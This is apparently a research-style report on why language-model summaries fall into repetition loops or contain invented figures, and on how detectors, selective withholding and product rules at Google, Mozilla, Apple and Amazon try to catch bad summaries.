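| Reinforcement learning, human preferences | 0.07% | 0.00% | 33.07 |
| Reinforcement learning, ROUGE | 0.52% | 0.02% | 41.43 |
| Reinforcement learning, topics listed by a 0.5B model | 0.18% | 0.00% | 38.63 |
| Reinforcement learning, topics listed by a 7B model | 0.12% | 0.00% | 39.62 |
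| Reinforcement learning, topics and ROUGE | 0.14% | 0.08% | 43.51 |

Supervised fine-tuning nearly tripled the failure rate on Multi-News, to about 220 of the 5,622 summaries. On Multi-XScience, where the base model almost never failed, the rate rose about eightyfold. Reinforcement learning kept the failure rate below 0.2%, except on Multi-News when ROUGE was the main reward.

One of the fine-tuned model's failures is a summary of a news story about the actor Russell Crowe walking out of a radio interview. It reads well for several sentences, then repeats the quotation "I'm a little dumbfounded that" over and over. Another failed summary, about removing noise from images, turns into a string of citation markers and ends by repeating the same one. The human-written paragraphs in Multi-XScience are full of such markers, so the model probably learned to produce them from those paragraphs.

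ROUGE scores do not reveal the problem. The version that failed most often has the second-highest ROUGE-1 score on Multi-News. If its runaway summaries all scored zero and the others averaged 45, the overall average would still be 43.24.

### Did reinforcement learning cure the loops?

Every version trained by reinforcement learning also received a reward for length:

length reward = exp(−|target length − actual length| ÷ target length).

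With a target of 300 tokens, the length reward is 1 for a summary of 300 tokens, 0.37 for one of 600, and 0.09 for a loop that reaches the training limit of 1,024. Li and colleagues added this reward because summaries in early trials grew to as much as five times the target length, and they think it also discouraged loops. No run left it out, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the other rewards. The topic reward probably contributed little, since repeating a sentence adds no new topics and so hardly changes the score.

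Reinforcement learning has one plausible advantage over supervised fine-tuning. It trains the model on its own output, so a loop can lower the reward, whereas supervised fine-tuning uses only human-written text.

Results from other tasks suggest that the choice of reward matters more than the use of reinforcement learning itself. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports loops in 56.8% of a Qwen model's answers to competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning lowered this to 48.1% with one reward and 26.5% with another. These figures use a broad definition of loops that includes answers with more than 20 phrases of self-correction.

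Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always cause loops. In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), models trained to review stories nearly always finished their outputs when they learned from scores and reviews alone. When the training examples also contained written-out reasoning, many outputs failed, and 3,551 of the 4,007 failures contained loops. In *One Byte, One Token* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on 200 clean long texts lowered the repetition rate on a long Chinese task from 20% to zero.

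Training against repetition can damage other abilities. The same model repeated itself, stuttered or hit the length limit in 11.9% of general answers. Extra fine-tuning followed by two rounds of training on pairs of good and bad answers cut this to 0.2%. But training on such pairs lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 97.7% to 80.7%, and accuracy was still only 92.7% when the fine-tuning came first.

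### What a length rule misses

Li and colleagues counted failures that they describe as repetitive and long (for example, more than 2,500 tokens). They mention no separate test for repetition. In English, 2,500 tokens is roughly 1,900 words, about seven times the length of a human Multi-News summary and sixteen times that of a Multi-XScience paragraph.

Such a rule catches loops that continue until the output reaches a high length limit, but misses any that stop sooner. Suppose a model writes a sound summary of 250 words and then repeats a 25-word sentence 20 times. The result has 750 words, or about 1,000 tokens, and would pass. A summary of normal length that states one fact three times would also pass. The rates in the table therefore understate repetition, perhaps by a lot.

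They may also make reinforcement learning look better than it is. The length reward trained those models to stop near the target, so a model that repeated itself within the target length would count as a success. Two members of Li's team read 200 summaries by these models and found no excessive repetition of topic words, which is somewhat reassuring.

A rule based on content can give a very different rate. In *One Byte, One Token*, 46% of the model's answers contained a repeated sequence of eight tokens, but only 4% to 6% contained a loop or a repeated whole sentence. *Right On Q* (2026), which studies mathematical reasoning, requires about eight consecutive repetitions of the same unit, or about 1,000 characters of stuck text. Repetitions with trivial changes, such as a rising number, still count, but purposeful lists and conclusions restated in new words do not. This definition would catch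 many loops that never reach 2,500 tokens, but not a sentence that occurs three times.

People can also judge repetition directly. For *What's Wrong?* (2024), at least three annotators judged whether each meeting summary contained repetition. Their agreement was 0.889 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reading a random sample of summaries would therefore be a practical way to find repetition that a length rule misses.

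### Correct figures in a useless summary

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, show that a looping summary can be factually accurate. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on three sets of data:

- 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing tasks, such as summarising a report.
- 3,500 examples of the same kind.
- 3,500 mixed examples, consisting of the first 1,000 plus financial questions and calculations.

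The test inputs were 160 synthetic texts and 80 excerpts from companies' annual reports.

The model trained on 3,500 writing examples repeated one sentence pattern until it reached the length limit on all 27 synthetic inputs that Li and Liu report. Their sample for human checking also contained 27 synthetic inputs, so the count probably covers that sample and not all 160. The repeated figures mostly matched the source. On the annual reports, the model looped only occasionally.

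Li and Liu think the model had learned the sentence structure of the synthetic reports too thoroughly without learning when to stop. The other two models did not loop this way, although one had just as many training examples, so the uniformity of the data probably mattered as well as the amount. The loops occurred on the inputs most like the training data, so a filter for unfamiliar documents would probably miss them.

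The looping even improved the model's measured accuracy. An automatic check flagged amounts of money as invented in 82.5% of summaries by the model with 1,000 examples, 64.6% by the looping model and 90.8% by the model with mixed training. Li and Liu attribute part of the looping model's lower rate to the loops, because a summary that repeats one sentence has no room for other figures, true or false. The check flagged only 5.4% of the original model's summaries, and most of those amounts were correct figures that it had misread.

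A check against the source typically splits a summary into claims and looks for support for each. A summary that repeats one true sentence ten times has ten supported claims and gets a perfect score, even if it leaves out everything else in the source. Detecting this failure requires a test for repetition or for missing content.

Fluent summaries with false figures and no repetition are just as easy to find. One excerpt, about Nvidia's data centre business, says that revenue rose 142% and gives no dollar amounts. The model trained on 1,000 examples produced a summary with revenue of "USD 1.3 billion", growth of 13% and operating cash flow of "USD 1038 million". All three figures are false, but a test for loops would miss them because the summary repeats nothing.

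Comparing many summaries, however, would reveal that the same model wrote "USD 3.3 billion" in 37% of them and "operating cash flow of USD" in 97%. These are stock phrases like the transfer-news advert, except that they carry invented figures. Li and Liu suggest filtering for a list of such phrases. At least one appeared in 236 of this model's 240 summaries, and 84% of those 236 also contained an invented amount. The rest were false alarms, all from documents that did contain figures, where a phrase such as "operating cash flow of USD" can be accurate. The filter would need testing on new summaries, because Li and Liu drew up the list from these same ones.

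They recommend a repetition penalty for the loops but report no test of one. Weidmann and colleagues found that a penalty strong enough to stop loops also harms formatting and fluency. Financial summaries, moreover, have to repeat currencies, units and company names. Even if a penalty stopped the loop, the model might not cover the rest of the report.

### No measured rate for the leading models

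In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) collected 178,105 very short summaries of scientific abstracts from five open models. Human summaries averaged 25 words with a standard deviation of 11, and Gemma 3's were similar. Llama 4's averaged 43 words with a standard deviation of 765, and Qwen3's averaged 153 with a standard deviation of 1,799, so some of these two models' outputs must have been far longer than average.

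Lyu and Ke print one repetitive summary from each model. The abstract given to Llama 4 describes mice that lack a transport protein in their nerve cells. The summary repeats the claim that a different protein, tau, "differentially inhibits the movement of dynein and kinesin", before breaking down into phrases about "the level of the level". Tau doesn't appear in the abstract, so the summary is inaccurate as well as repetitive.

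Qwen3's output is long because it includes the model's reasoning, even though Lyu and Ke had switched off reasoning mode. It also discusses power cuts after cyclones, although the abstract was about sea urchin genes. A length rule would correctly reject this output but mislabel it as a loop.

Lyu and Ke did not count the loops, and the spread in length isn't enough to work out how many summaries failed. Llama 4's mean and standard deviation would result if 20 outputs had 32,300 words each and the other 35,601 averaged 25 words. That would be a failure rate of 0.06%, but many other combinations fit equally well.

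No rate of runaway repetition appears to have been published for the leading models of 2026. *LZ Penalty* (2025) shows a screenshot of Gemini 2.5 Pro looping in a programming tool and calls such failures uncommon, but gives no figure. The loop rates of small fine-tuned models are not a substitute, because training alone changed them manyfold.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing the necessary data. In it, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 each summarised 11,499 inputs, including novels, legal texts, news and recorded talks. The models used a less varied vocabulary than human writers in all five collections, partly because they kept reusing the subject's technical terms. This is a stylistic difference, not evidence of loops. In a smaller test on 120 inputs, annotators preferred the human summary for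 conciseness in 49% of comparisons, so the models were not noticeably long-winded on average.

Averages like these could easily hide rare failures. If one summary in a thousand looped, only about 57 of the 57,495 would be affected. A 2,500-token threshold would find none of them, because Liu and colleagues capped each summary at 1,024 tokens. Searching the same summaries for repeated sentences would give a first estimate of how often they loop.

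## Predicting bad summaries and withholding them: an experiment with PEGASUS

A test for repeated words can't catch a bad summary that repeats nothing. A system could instead predict the overall quality of each summary and withhold those with low predicted quality. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) call this selective generation in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*.

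The experiment used a PEGASUS model trained on XSum to write short summaries of BBC articles, and tested it on documents from five other collections. CNN/DailyMail contains news, as does Newsroom, which draws on 38 publishers. Reddit TIFU contains Reddit stories, and SAMSum and ForumSum contain casual conversations, all of which are much less like BBC articles.

For some CNN/DailyMail articles, the whole summary was "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase like the transfer-news advert. One of these articles was about a man who jumped into a creek in his underwear to escape the police, and another about a crisp shaped like a skull. Ren and colleagues call this failure common but don't say how often it occurred.

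### Measuring how unfamiliar a text is

Their detector uses the hidden states that the network has already calculated, so it adds almost no computing cost. It works as follows:

1. Average the encoder's final hidden states over the document's L tokens: z = (h_1 + … + h_L) ÷ L. This gives one list of numbers, z, for the whole document.
2. Do this for 10,000 XSum training articles and fit a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the results. The Gaussian has a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together.
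3. Fit a second Gaussian, with centre μ_0 and covariance Σ_0, to 10,000 documents from C4, a large collection of ordinary web pages.
4. For a new document, calculate the Mahalanobis distance to the first Gaussian, MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ), and the distance MD_0(z) to the second in the same way. Each is a squared distance from the centre, scaled by the normal amount of variation.
5. Subtract the second distance from the first: RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD_0(z). A high score suggests an unfamiliar document.

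In one dimension, the Mahalanobis distance is (x − mean)² ÷ variance. Suppose the training articles have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the web pages have a mean of 3 and a variance of 4.

| Document's position x | Distance to training articles | Distance to web pages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.56 | −1.31 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| −2 | 4 | 6.25 | −2.25 |

The documents at 2 and −2 are equally far from the training articles, but only the one at 2 gets a high score, because it looks more like an ordinary web page. A weakness of the subtraction is that an unusual document can still score as familiar if it resembles the web pages even less than it resembles the training articles.

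Ren and colleagues also calculate an output score from the average of the decoder's final hidden states for the summary. For this score, they fit the first Gaussian to human-written XSum summaries and the second to the summaries PEGASUS wrote for the web pages. Many of the PEGASUS summaries are probably poor, since the model never learned to summarise such pages. The score therefore compares a new summary with good human writing and with the model's output on unfamiliar material.

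They also trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression, to tell the two sets of averages apart.

### Detecting unfamiliar documents

The table shows how well each score separates the other collections from XSum, measured by AUROC. The support score comes from a separate model that judges whether the article supports the summary.

| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit | ForumSum | SAMSum |
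|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Support score | 0.440 | 0.469 | 0.709 | 0.638 | 0.743 |
| Input score (RMD) | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Output score (RMD) | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Classifier on the output | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

The distance scores were far better than perplexity at recognising news from other publishers. Perplexity did worse than guessing on CNN/DailyMail, because the model tended to be more confident about those summaries than about its BBC ones. Averaging the perplexity over ten runs, with random parts of the network switched off each time, raised its AUROC only to 0.497.

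The detector can also show which part of a document is unfamiliar. Ren and colleagues removed one sentence at a time from a Newsroom article and recalculated the score. The sentences that raised the score were tweets with emojis, picked up when the article was collected from the web. A system could sometimes clean up such a document instead of withholding its summary.

### Why perplexity fails on unfamiliar input

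Perplexity depends only on the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote:

perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ T) × Σ log p(y_t)),

where T is the number of tokens in the summary and p(y_t) is the probability of the token at position t, given the document and the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 0.9, perplexity is 1.11, whether or not the summary has anything to do with the document. A good summary can easily have a higher perplexity. If several wordings would do equally well and each chosen token has a probability of 0.4, perplexity is 2.5.

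Perplexity is still somewhat informative on BBC articles, because training pushed the model to give high probabilities to the words of good BBC summaries. The model had no comparable training on Reddit stories or conversations, so low perplexity there may not indicate a good summary. Ren and colleagues combine perplexity with the distance scores because the two measure different kinds of uncertainty. Perplexity mainly reflects how many reasonable continuations there are, while the distance scores reflect a lack of similar training data.

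### Predicting human ratings

The model can still summarise an unfamiliar document well, so Ren and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict summary quality. ROUGE was a poor measure of quality because the style of the reference summaries differs between collections.

They therefore paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate 100 summaries from each of four collections. Three workers read each document and rated its summary from 1 (poor) to 5 (great), and the researchers took the median. The instructions asked workers to consider whether the summary was informative, faithful to the article and fluent, and listed "does it repeat itself?" under fluency. The average rating was 3.49 for XSum, 3.12 for CNN/DailyMail, 2.25 for Reddit and 1.88 for SAMSum.

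Kendall's correlation measures how well a score ranks summaries by rating. It is the share of summary pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. The table reverses the sign where necessary, so a positive number always means useful prediction.

| Score | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit | SAMSum | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
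| Support score | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |
| Input score | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Output score | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Classifier on the output | 0.199 | −0.100 | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.213 |
| Perplexity and output score, ranks added | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
| Perplexity, input and output scores, regression | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 |

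The last two rows are the combined scores. One adds a summary's percentile rank for perplexity to its percentile rank for the output score. A summary at the 40th percentile on one measure and the 90th on the other gets 130, and higher totals predict lower quality. The other combined score is a linear regression that the researchers fitted to ROUGE-1 on a random tenth of the data.

Combining the scores raised the overall correlation from 0.300 to 0.422. Ignoring ties, this means the share of pairs in the right order rose from 65% to 71%. That is a useful improvement, but the combined score still puts more than a quarter of pairs in the wrong order.

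Much of the overall correlation comes from differences between the collections. The input score has a correlation of 0.336 over all the data but almost none within XSum, CNN/DailyMail or Reddit. It mostly reflects which collection a document comes from, and average summary quality differs between collections. A service that received only BBC-style news would gain little from it. The combined scores do better on CNN/DailyMail, but on XSum they are no better than perplexity alone. With only 100 ratings per collection, a correlation below about 0.13 within one collection could easily be chance.

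The classifier is the best at detecting unfamiliar news but the worst at predicting ratings overall. It separates CNN/DailyMail articles from XSum's BBC articles about as sharply as it separates conversations from them, although the CNN/DailyMail summaries were nearly as good as the BBC ones. The distance scores match the ratings better because they place other publishers' news between BBC articles and conversations.

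### Quality against the share withheld

To see what a user would gain, Ren and colleagues ranked the 400 rated summaries by predicted quality. They withheld the worst 1%, then 2%, and so on, and averaged the ratings of the rest each time. With a good predictor, this average rises quickly as more summaries are withheld. The combined scores gave the highest average at almost every percentage withheld. The area under the curve of average rating against share withheld, with ratings divided by five, was 0.458 for perplexity, 0.469 for the support score and 0.481 for the regression, so the differences were modest.

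The system withheld Reddit and SAMSum summaries first. It withheld almost none from XSum and CNN/DailyMail until it had withheld more than 30% of the total. A crude rule that withheld every Reddit and SAMSum summary and nothing else would raise the average rating from about 2.7 to 3.3, but it would remove half the output.

Such a rule would also discard good summaries. The Reddit average of 2.25 means that at least 9 of the 100 summaries had a median rating of 3 or more, and the real number was probably higher.

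It would also keep some of the worst summaries. Both "All images are copyrighted" summaries had the lowest possible rating, 1 out of 5, and were among the three CNN/DailyMail summaries with the worst combined scores. A system that withheld 30% of all summaries would probably still have shown them, because almost no CNN/DailyMail summaries had been withheld at that point. Searching for that exact sentence would take less computation and stop it more reliably.

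### What the experiment says about repetition

The workers took repetition into account but gave each summary only one overall rating. Nobody labelled which summaries contained repetition, so the experiment provides no false-alarm rate or precision for detecting it.

Ren and colleagues mention repetition when explaining why the output score was better than the input score at detecting other publishers' news. They suggest that bad summaries, such as ones with repeated or irrelevant text, look very different from human-written ones. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Summaries of American news may also look different because they mention different people and places.

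Averaging the hidden states could hide repetition. If a summary repeats one sentence ten times and each copy produces the same hidden states, the average is the same as for a single copy. In practice the states will differ, because each copy has different text before it, and the research on repetition features found that some internal activity rises when a loop begins. It is an open question whether these changes are large enough to move the average far from that of normal summaries.

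One of the paper's examples shows the detector passing a summary that restates a fact. Four injured Bayern Munich players had missed a football match. The summary names all four, including Arjen Robben, and says that they missed it. It then describes Robben's work as a television pundit and ends by saying that he "was unavailable for the Champions League clash with an abdominal injury". The combined score placed this summary among the three best for CNN/DailyMail, and the workers gave it 4 out of 5. The repetition is mild, because the last sentence adds the reason for Robben's absence, but a system that relied on this score would not catch it.

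The last part of that summary is copied word for word from the article, and the other two summaries in the top three are close copies of single sentences. Copying tends to produce fluent, accurate text, so it may deserve a good score, but it could also carry over repetition from the article.

### Applying the idea to large language models

In a follow-up, *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (2023), Ren, Zhao and colleagues give two reasons why the distance scores are hard to use with large language models. The training data is too large to describe with a fitted distribution, and extracting the hidden states from a finished product takes a lot of engineering. They instead had PaLM 2 judge its own output, for instance by asking it whether a summary was concise and comprehensive.

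Self-evaluation worked on questions about common misconceptions, where the best score had an AUROC of 0.75. It hardly worked on summaries of Reddit posts, where the best score had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.53 for the average log-probability per token. The quality labels came from another model whose labels match human ratings only 71% of the time, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

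Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, returned to the distance scores with two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They measured success with the prediction-rejection ratio, which *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) defines as

PRR = (A_score − A_random) ÷ (A_perfect − A_random).

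Each A is the area under a curve of quality against share withheld. The three curves come from ranking the outputs by the score being tested, at random, and by their true quality. If these areas are 0.62, 0.50 and 0.80, PRR is 0.12 ÷ 0.30 = 0.4. PRR is 0 for a score no better than chance and negative for one that tends to withhold the better outputs.

Distances from averaged hidden states, as in the 2022 experiment, mostly scored close to zero or below. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) had also reported poor results for most such methods. These findings fit the PEGASUS correlations within single collections. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested each collection separately, so distinguishing news from conversations did not improve a method's results. On XSum alone, the 2022 distance scores also had correlations close to zero.

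Vazhentsev and colleagues got better results by calculating a distance for every token at every layer and averaging only afterwards. They fitted the Gaussian only to tokens from good outputs, then trained a linear regression to predict quality from the distances. The table compares one version, which also uses the probability of the whole output, with simpler scores on Llama 3.1 8B. "ROUGE" means they measured quality by ROUGE-L, and "support" means a separate model judged whether the source supports the summary.

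| Score | XSum, ROUGE | XSum, support | SAMSum, ROUGE | SAMSum, support | CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE | CNN/DailyMail, support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | −0.384 | −0.108 | 0.080 | 0.308 | 0.150 | 0.242 |
| Probability of the whole output | −0.343 | −0.128 | 0.452 | 0.218 | 0.021 | 0.096 |
| Token distances and probability | 0.395 | 0.187 | 0.486 | 0.297 | 0.126 | 0.048 |

On XSum, withholding the summaries with the highest perplexity was considerably worse than withholding summaries at random, and the same was true of Gemma. The trained score worked well on XSum, but on CNN/DailyMail it did worse than perplexity on both measures. No single score was reliable across all three collections.

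The trained score also needs examples from the kind of text it will be used on. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on other collections and tested it on SAMSum, its PRR by ROUGE fell from 0.486 to 0.413, below the 0.452 that the output's probability achieves without training. The trained score's main advantage is speed, since it adds 5% to 8% to the running time, while methods that generate several outputs and compare them add more than 300%.

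### Withholding whole summaries or flagging sentences

Withholding whole summaries can be very wasteful, even with a strong detector. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on medical summaries by Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5-mini rated how well the source supported each sentence, and the system withheld a summary if its least-supported sentence scored below a threshold. They set the threshold so that, on average, the system would release a summary with an unsupported sentence for at most 15% of documents.

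To meet this target, the system had to withhold between 28% and 84% of the summaries, depending on the collection. It withheld between 6% and 73% of the summaries that contained no unsupported sentences.

Length explains part of this. In one collection of hospital discharge summaries, each summary had about 36 sentences, and 8.5% of sentences were unsupported. If these errors were spread at random, 96% of the summaries would contain at least one, so a rule that let few summaries with errors through would have to reject most summaries.

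The choice of rule also affects how many summaries the system withholds. For radiology reports, when the system judged each summary by its least-supported sentence, it withheld 68% of summaries and released an unsupported sentence for 2.5% of documents, far below the permitted 15%. When it used the average support of all the sentences instead, it withheld 29% and released an unsupported sentence for 14.9% of documents.

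Bedi and colleagues prefer to keep the summary and flag the doubtful sentences for a doctor to check. Their method met the same target while flagging only 8% to 24% of sentences. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes a related method for question answering that splits an answer into separate claims and removes the doubtful ones.

A monitor can also act before the output is complete. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's attention after every token or short run of tokens and can stop the model partway through, adding less than 8% overhead to generation. The paper tests this on hallucinations and on attempts to get around a model's safety rules, not on repetition. Stopping early would be especially useful for runaway loops.

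Flagging sentences should also work well for repetition, because a repeated sentence is easy to point out and the rest of the summary may be sound. But the support check in *CARE* would pass repeated true sentences, such as those in the looping financial summaries, so the system would need a separate test for repetition.

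## Google's document and chat summaries: products that withhold weak output

In 2022 Google added automatic summaries to its word processor, Docs, and its messaging service, Chat. Both products used a smaller model derived from PEGASUS, and both sometimes showed no summary.

### Docs: a suggestion when the model is confident

Google (2022) announced the Docs feature in February and said that customers on some business plans would see suggested summaries "in certain cases". A month later, Saleh and Kannan explained that the model suggests one or two sentences, and only for documents where it is most confident. A blue icon appears when a suggestion is available, and the writer can accept, edit or ignore it.

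Saleh and Kannan list meeting notes, recipes, lesson plans and CVs among the documents that are unsuitable for summaries or hard to summarise. Early training data mixed many types of document and summary, which made it harder for the model to learn. A smaller, more consistent set gave better results. It may also have left more Docs users with documents unlike the training data, which would make it more important to withhold weak suggestions.

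Google doesn't explain how it measured confidence. If it used only the probabilities of the generated words, a repetition loop could easily pass the filter, because models assign higher probabilities to text as they repeat it. In Docs this would do little harm, since the writer sees the suggestion before any reader does and would notice a repeated sentence.

### Chat: three measures against weak summaries

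Chat has no such human check. *Conversation Summaries in Google Chat* (Saleh and Wang, 2022) describes a card that appears when someone opens a group conversation with unread messages. The card lists a summary of each topic. Most summaries were useful and accurate, but user reports revealed two main faults: misattribution, where the model confuses who said or did something, and misrepresentation, where the summary distorts or contradicts the conversation.

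Google took three measures:

- **Training data closer to real chats.** The team had fine-tuned PEGASUS on ForumSum, a collection of more than 6,000 conversations from internet forums with human-written summaries. Workplace chats differ in their abbreviations, special symbols and ways of mentioning people. The team reformatted the data to reduce these differences and added training examples in the missing styles.
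- **Rules about when to summarise.** A summary is less useful if the conversation is very short, or if the user is taking part in it and has few unread messages.
- **Checks on the finished summary.** A set of "heuristics and models" estimates its overall quality and looks for misattribution and misrepresentation. Chat doesn't show summaries that fail.

As better training data makes bad summaries rarer, a larger share of the summaries a detector flags are good ones. Suppose a detector catches 80% of bad summaries and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If 10% of all summaries are bad, 64% of the flagged ones are bad. If better training data cuts the bad share to 2%, only about 25% of the flagged ones are. The threshold therefore needs resetting whenever the model improves.

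### Summaries prepared in advance

Both teams made the model faster by distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. They kept a Transformer encoder but replaced the decoder with a recurrent one. A Transformer decoder compares each new token with every earlier token of the summary, so the 50th token requires 49 comparisons in each attention calculation. A recurrent decoder updates a state of fixed size, so each token takes about the same amount of work. Saleh and Kannan report that quality remained on a par with the original model's.

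Chat users still noticed a delay, so Google generated a new summary whenever someone sent, edited or deleted a message. It stored each summary temporarily so that it was ready when a user opened the conversation.

Saleh and Wang present this only as a way to avoid the delay, but it also leaves time for checks. A two-second check would annoy users after a click, but they wouldn't notice it if it ran before they arrived. There might also be time to write and check a second draft.

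The disadvantage is wasted computing. If 40 messages arrive before a user opens the conversation, Chat may write and check 40 summaries but show only one. Searching each summary for repeated sentences would add almost no computation, whereas using a second neural network to compare it with the conversation could add a lot.

### How much the Google evidence is worth

The two products show that withholding summaries was practical in widely used software. How well it worked is unclear, because Google published no detection rate, false-alarm rate or share of summaries withheld. Saleh and Wang say that the changes to the training data reduced low-quality summaries, but they don't say by how much, and they give no separate result for the checks. The PEGASUS experiment from the same year gives figures for this kind of filter, but Saleh and Wang don't say whether Chat used its scores.

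Neither team lists repetition among the model's faults, so there is even less evidence about it. It may have been rare, since summaries of one to three sentences leave little room for it. The heuristics may also have removed repetitive summaries before users could see and report them.

Users can't report a good summary that the system withheld. A company that relies on complaints will therefore hear about the bad summaries its filter missed but not the good ones it withheld, and may make the filter too strict. Reviewing a random sample of withheld summaries would correct this.

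### Gemini summaries on request

Google's newer summaries use its Gemini models, and users often have to ask for them:

- In Docs, Google's *Summarize your document in Docs with Gemini* tells users to insert an "AI summary" block, which they can then refresh, accept or discard.
- In Chat, Google (2024) introduced a "Summarize" button for unread conversations. Google now also shows summaries automatically in busy group conversations. It excludes messages with apps and conversations whose history is off.
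- In Gmail, Google's *New Gemini summary cards now available in the Gmail app* (2025) announced automatic summaries for emails where they are helpful, such as long threads. Other emails keep a button.
- In the video-meeting service Meet, Google warns that a summary may be "incomplete, inaccurate, or not generated". The possible reasons it gives are a breach of its acceptable-use policy, a connection problem or a meeting shorter than 15 minutes.

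The Gmail rule closely resembles Chat's earlier rules about when to summarise. But Google doesn't mention withholding a finished summary for poor quality in its instructions for these products. It warns Docs and Chat users that Gemini may be inaccurate and asks them to rate the results. Google may still run undocumented quality checks.

Withholding a summary silently is harder to justify when the user has asked for one. A Chat user who sees no summary card may not realise that one was possible, but if nothing happens after a click, the product seems broken. The product therefore needs to show a message, which lets users see when it has blocked a summary wrongly. Pereira (2024), in *The model attempted to output text in an untested language*, complained that the model built into Google's Chrome browser kept blocking its own output, even for simple web pages. A member of the discussion group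 replied by asking for examples. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem was, but users would never have given this feedback about a silent filter.

Google explains why it skips summaries most fully in its documentation for a developer search service. Google Cloud's *Class SummarySkippedReason (0.16.0)* lists ten reasons, including a lack of relevant search results, a possible policy violation and a time-out. None concerns repetition or poor writing. For two of these reasons, Google Cloud's *Get search summaries (Legacy)* shows that the user instead receives a stock sentence beginning "We do not have a summary for your query", followed by ordinary search results.

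### Other products with published rules

Amazon's call-centre software, Connect, also explains missing summaries. *View generative AI-powered post-contact summaries in Amazon Connect*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, lists five error messages with matching codes. One appears when a participant in a call has said nothing. Another refers to failed "security and quality guardrails". This message is only weak evidence that Connect checks summaries for bad writing, because the only cause AWS describes is personal information in the conversation.

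Mozilla publishes the full code of a summary filter in its Firefox browser. As Mozilla's *Exploring on-device AI link previews in Firefox* explains, a user can point at a link and see three key points from the page behind it. A model with about 360 million parameters writes them on the user's own computer. The code from Mozilla works as follows:

1. It splits the article into sentences and drops any that have fewer than five words or 14 characters, or that lack final punctuation. By default, the model receives the first six that remain.
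2. It limits the output to one token for every 3.5 characters of this input. An input of 700 characters allows 200 tokens.
3. While the model writes, the code waits until a sentence is complete and the next has begun. It then shows the sentence, unless the sentence is shorter than an adjustable minimum.
4. If a block list is on and the sentence contains a listed word, the code drops that sentence and stops the model.
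5. It also stops the model once it reaches the maximum number of sentences.

In Mozilla's tests, a blocked word in the first sentence leaves the user with no summary, and one in the second leaves only the first sentence. The limits on length and number of sentences would also cut short most repetition loops.

However, the code never compares sentences with one another, so the model could fill all three key points with the same sentence. It also does not remove duplicates from the article. One test supplies the same sentence 100 times and checks that six copies reach the model.

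A check for duplicates would fit easily into step 4. Firefox shows each sentence as soon as it is ready, so it can't withdraw the first when the second turns out to be a copy. But the first may be good, so Firefox could drop the second and stop there.

Apple tackles repetition earlier, before it generates its summaries of App Store reviews. Apple first removes reviews that contain spam, profanity or fraud. One language model then breaks the remaining reviews into single points, and another gives each point a topic. The system merges topics with similar meanings or names before a third model writes a paragraph of 100 to 300 characters.

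Merging by meaning can catch differently worded versions of the same complaint, which a search for repeated words would miss. But the last model can still repeat itself, and Apple describes no automatic check on the finished paragraph. Human raters judged thousands of sample summaries during development. Users and developers can also report bad summaries, according to Maginative's *Apple is Bringing AI-Generated App Review Summaries to iOS 18.4*.

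### Apple's withdrawal of news summaries

Apple had far more trouble with its summaries of phone notifications. Some BBC readers received a summary with the false news that Luigi Mangione, accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC complained in December 2024, and in January 2025 Apple suspended notification summaries for all news and entertainment apps (BBC, *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*).

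Withdrawing the whole category removed every accurate news summary along with the false ones, but false headlines are hard to filter. They can be fluent and free of repetition, so a filter would have to compare each one with the original notification and detect the change in meaning. Repeated sentences are visible in the summary itself, so a company that could detect them reliably would not need to withdraw a whole category.

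Apple brought the news summaries back in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that users could choose which categories to summarise, and that italics and a label marked the news summaries as machine-written. Apple said it had improved them. It also added a red warning that summarising "may change the meaning of original headlines", quoted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*, and left users to check the headlines themselves.

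### Showing nothing, trying again or quoting the source

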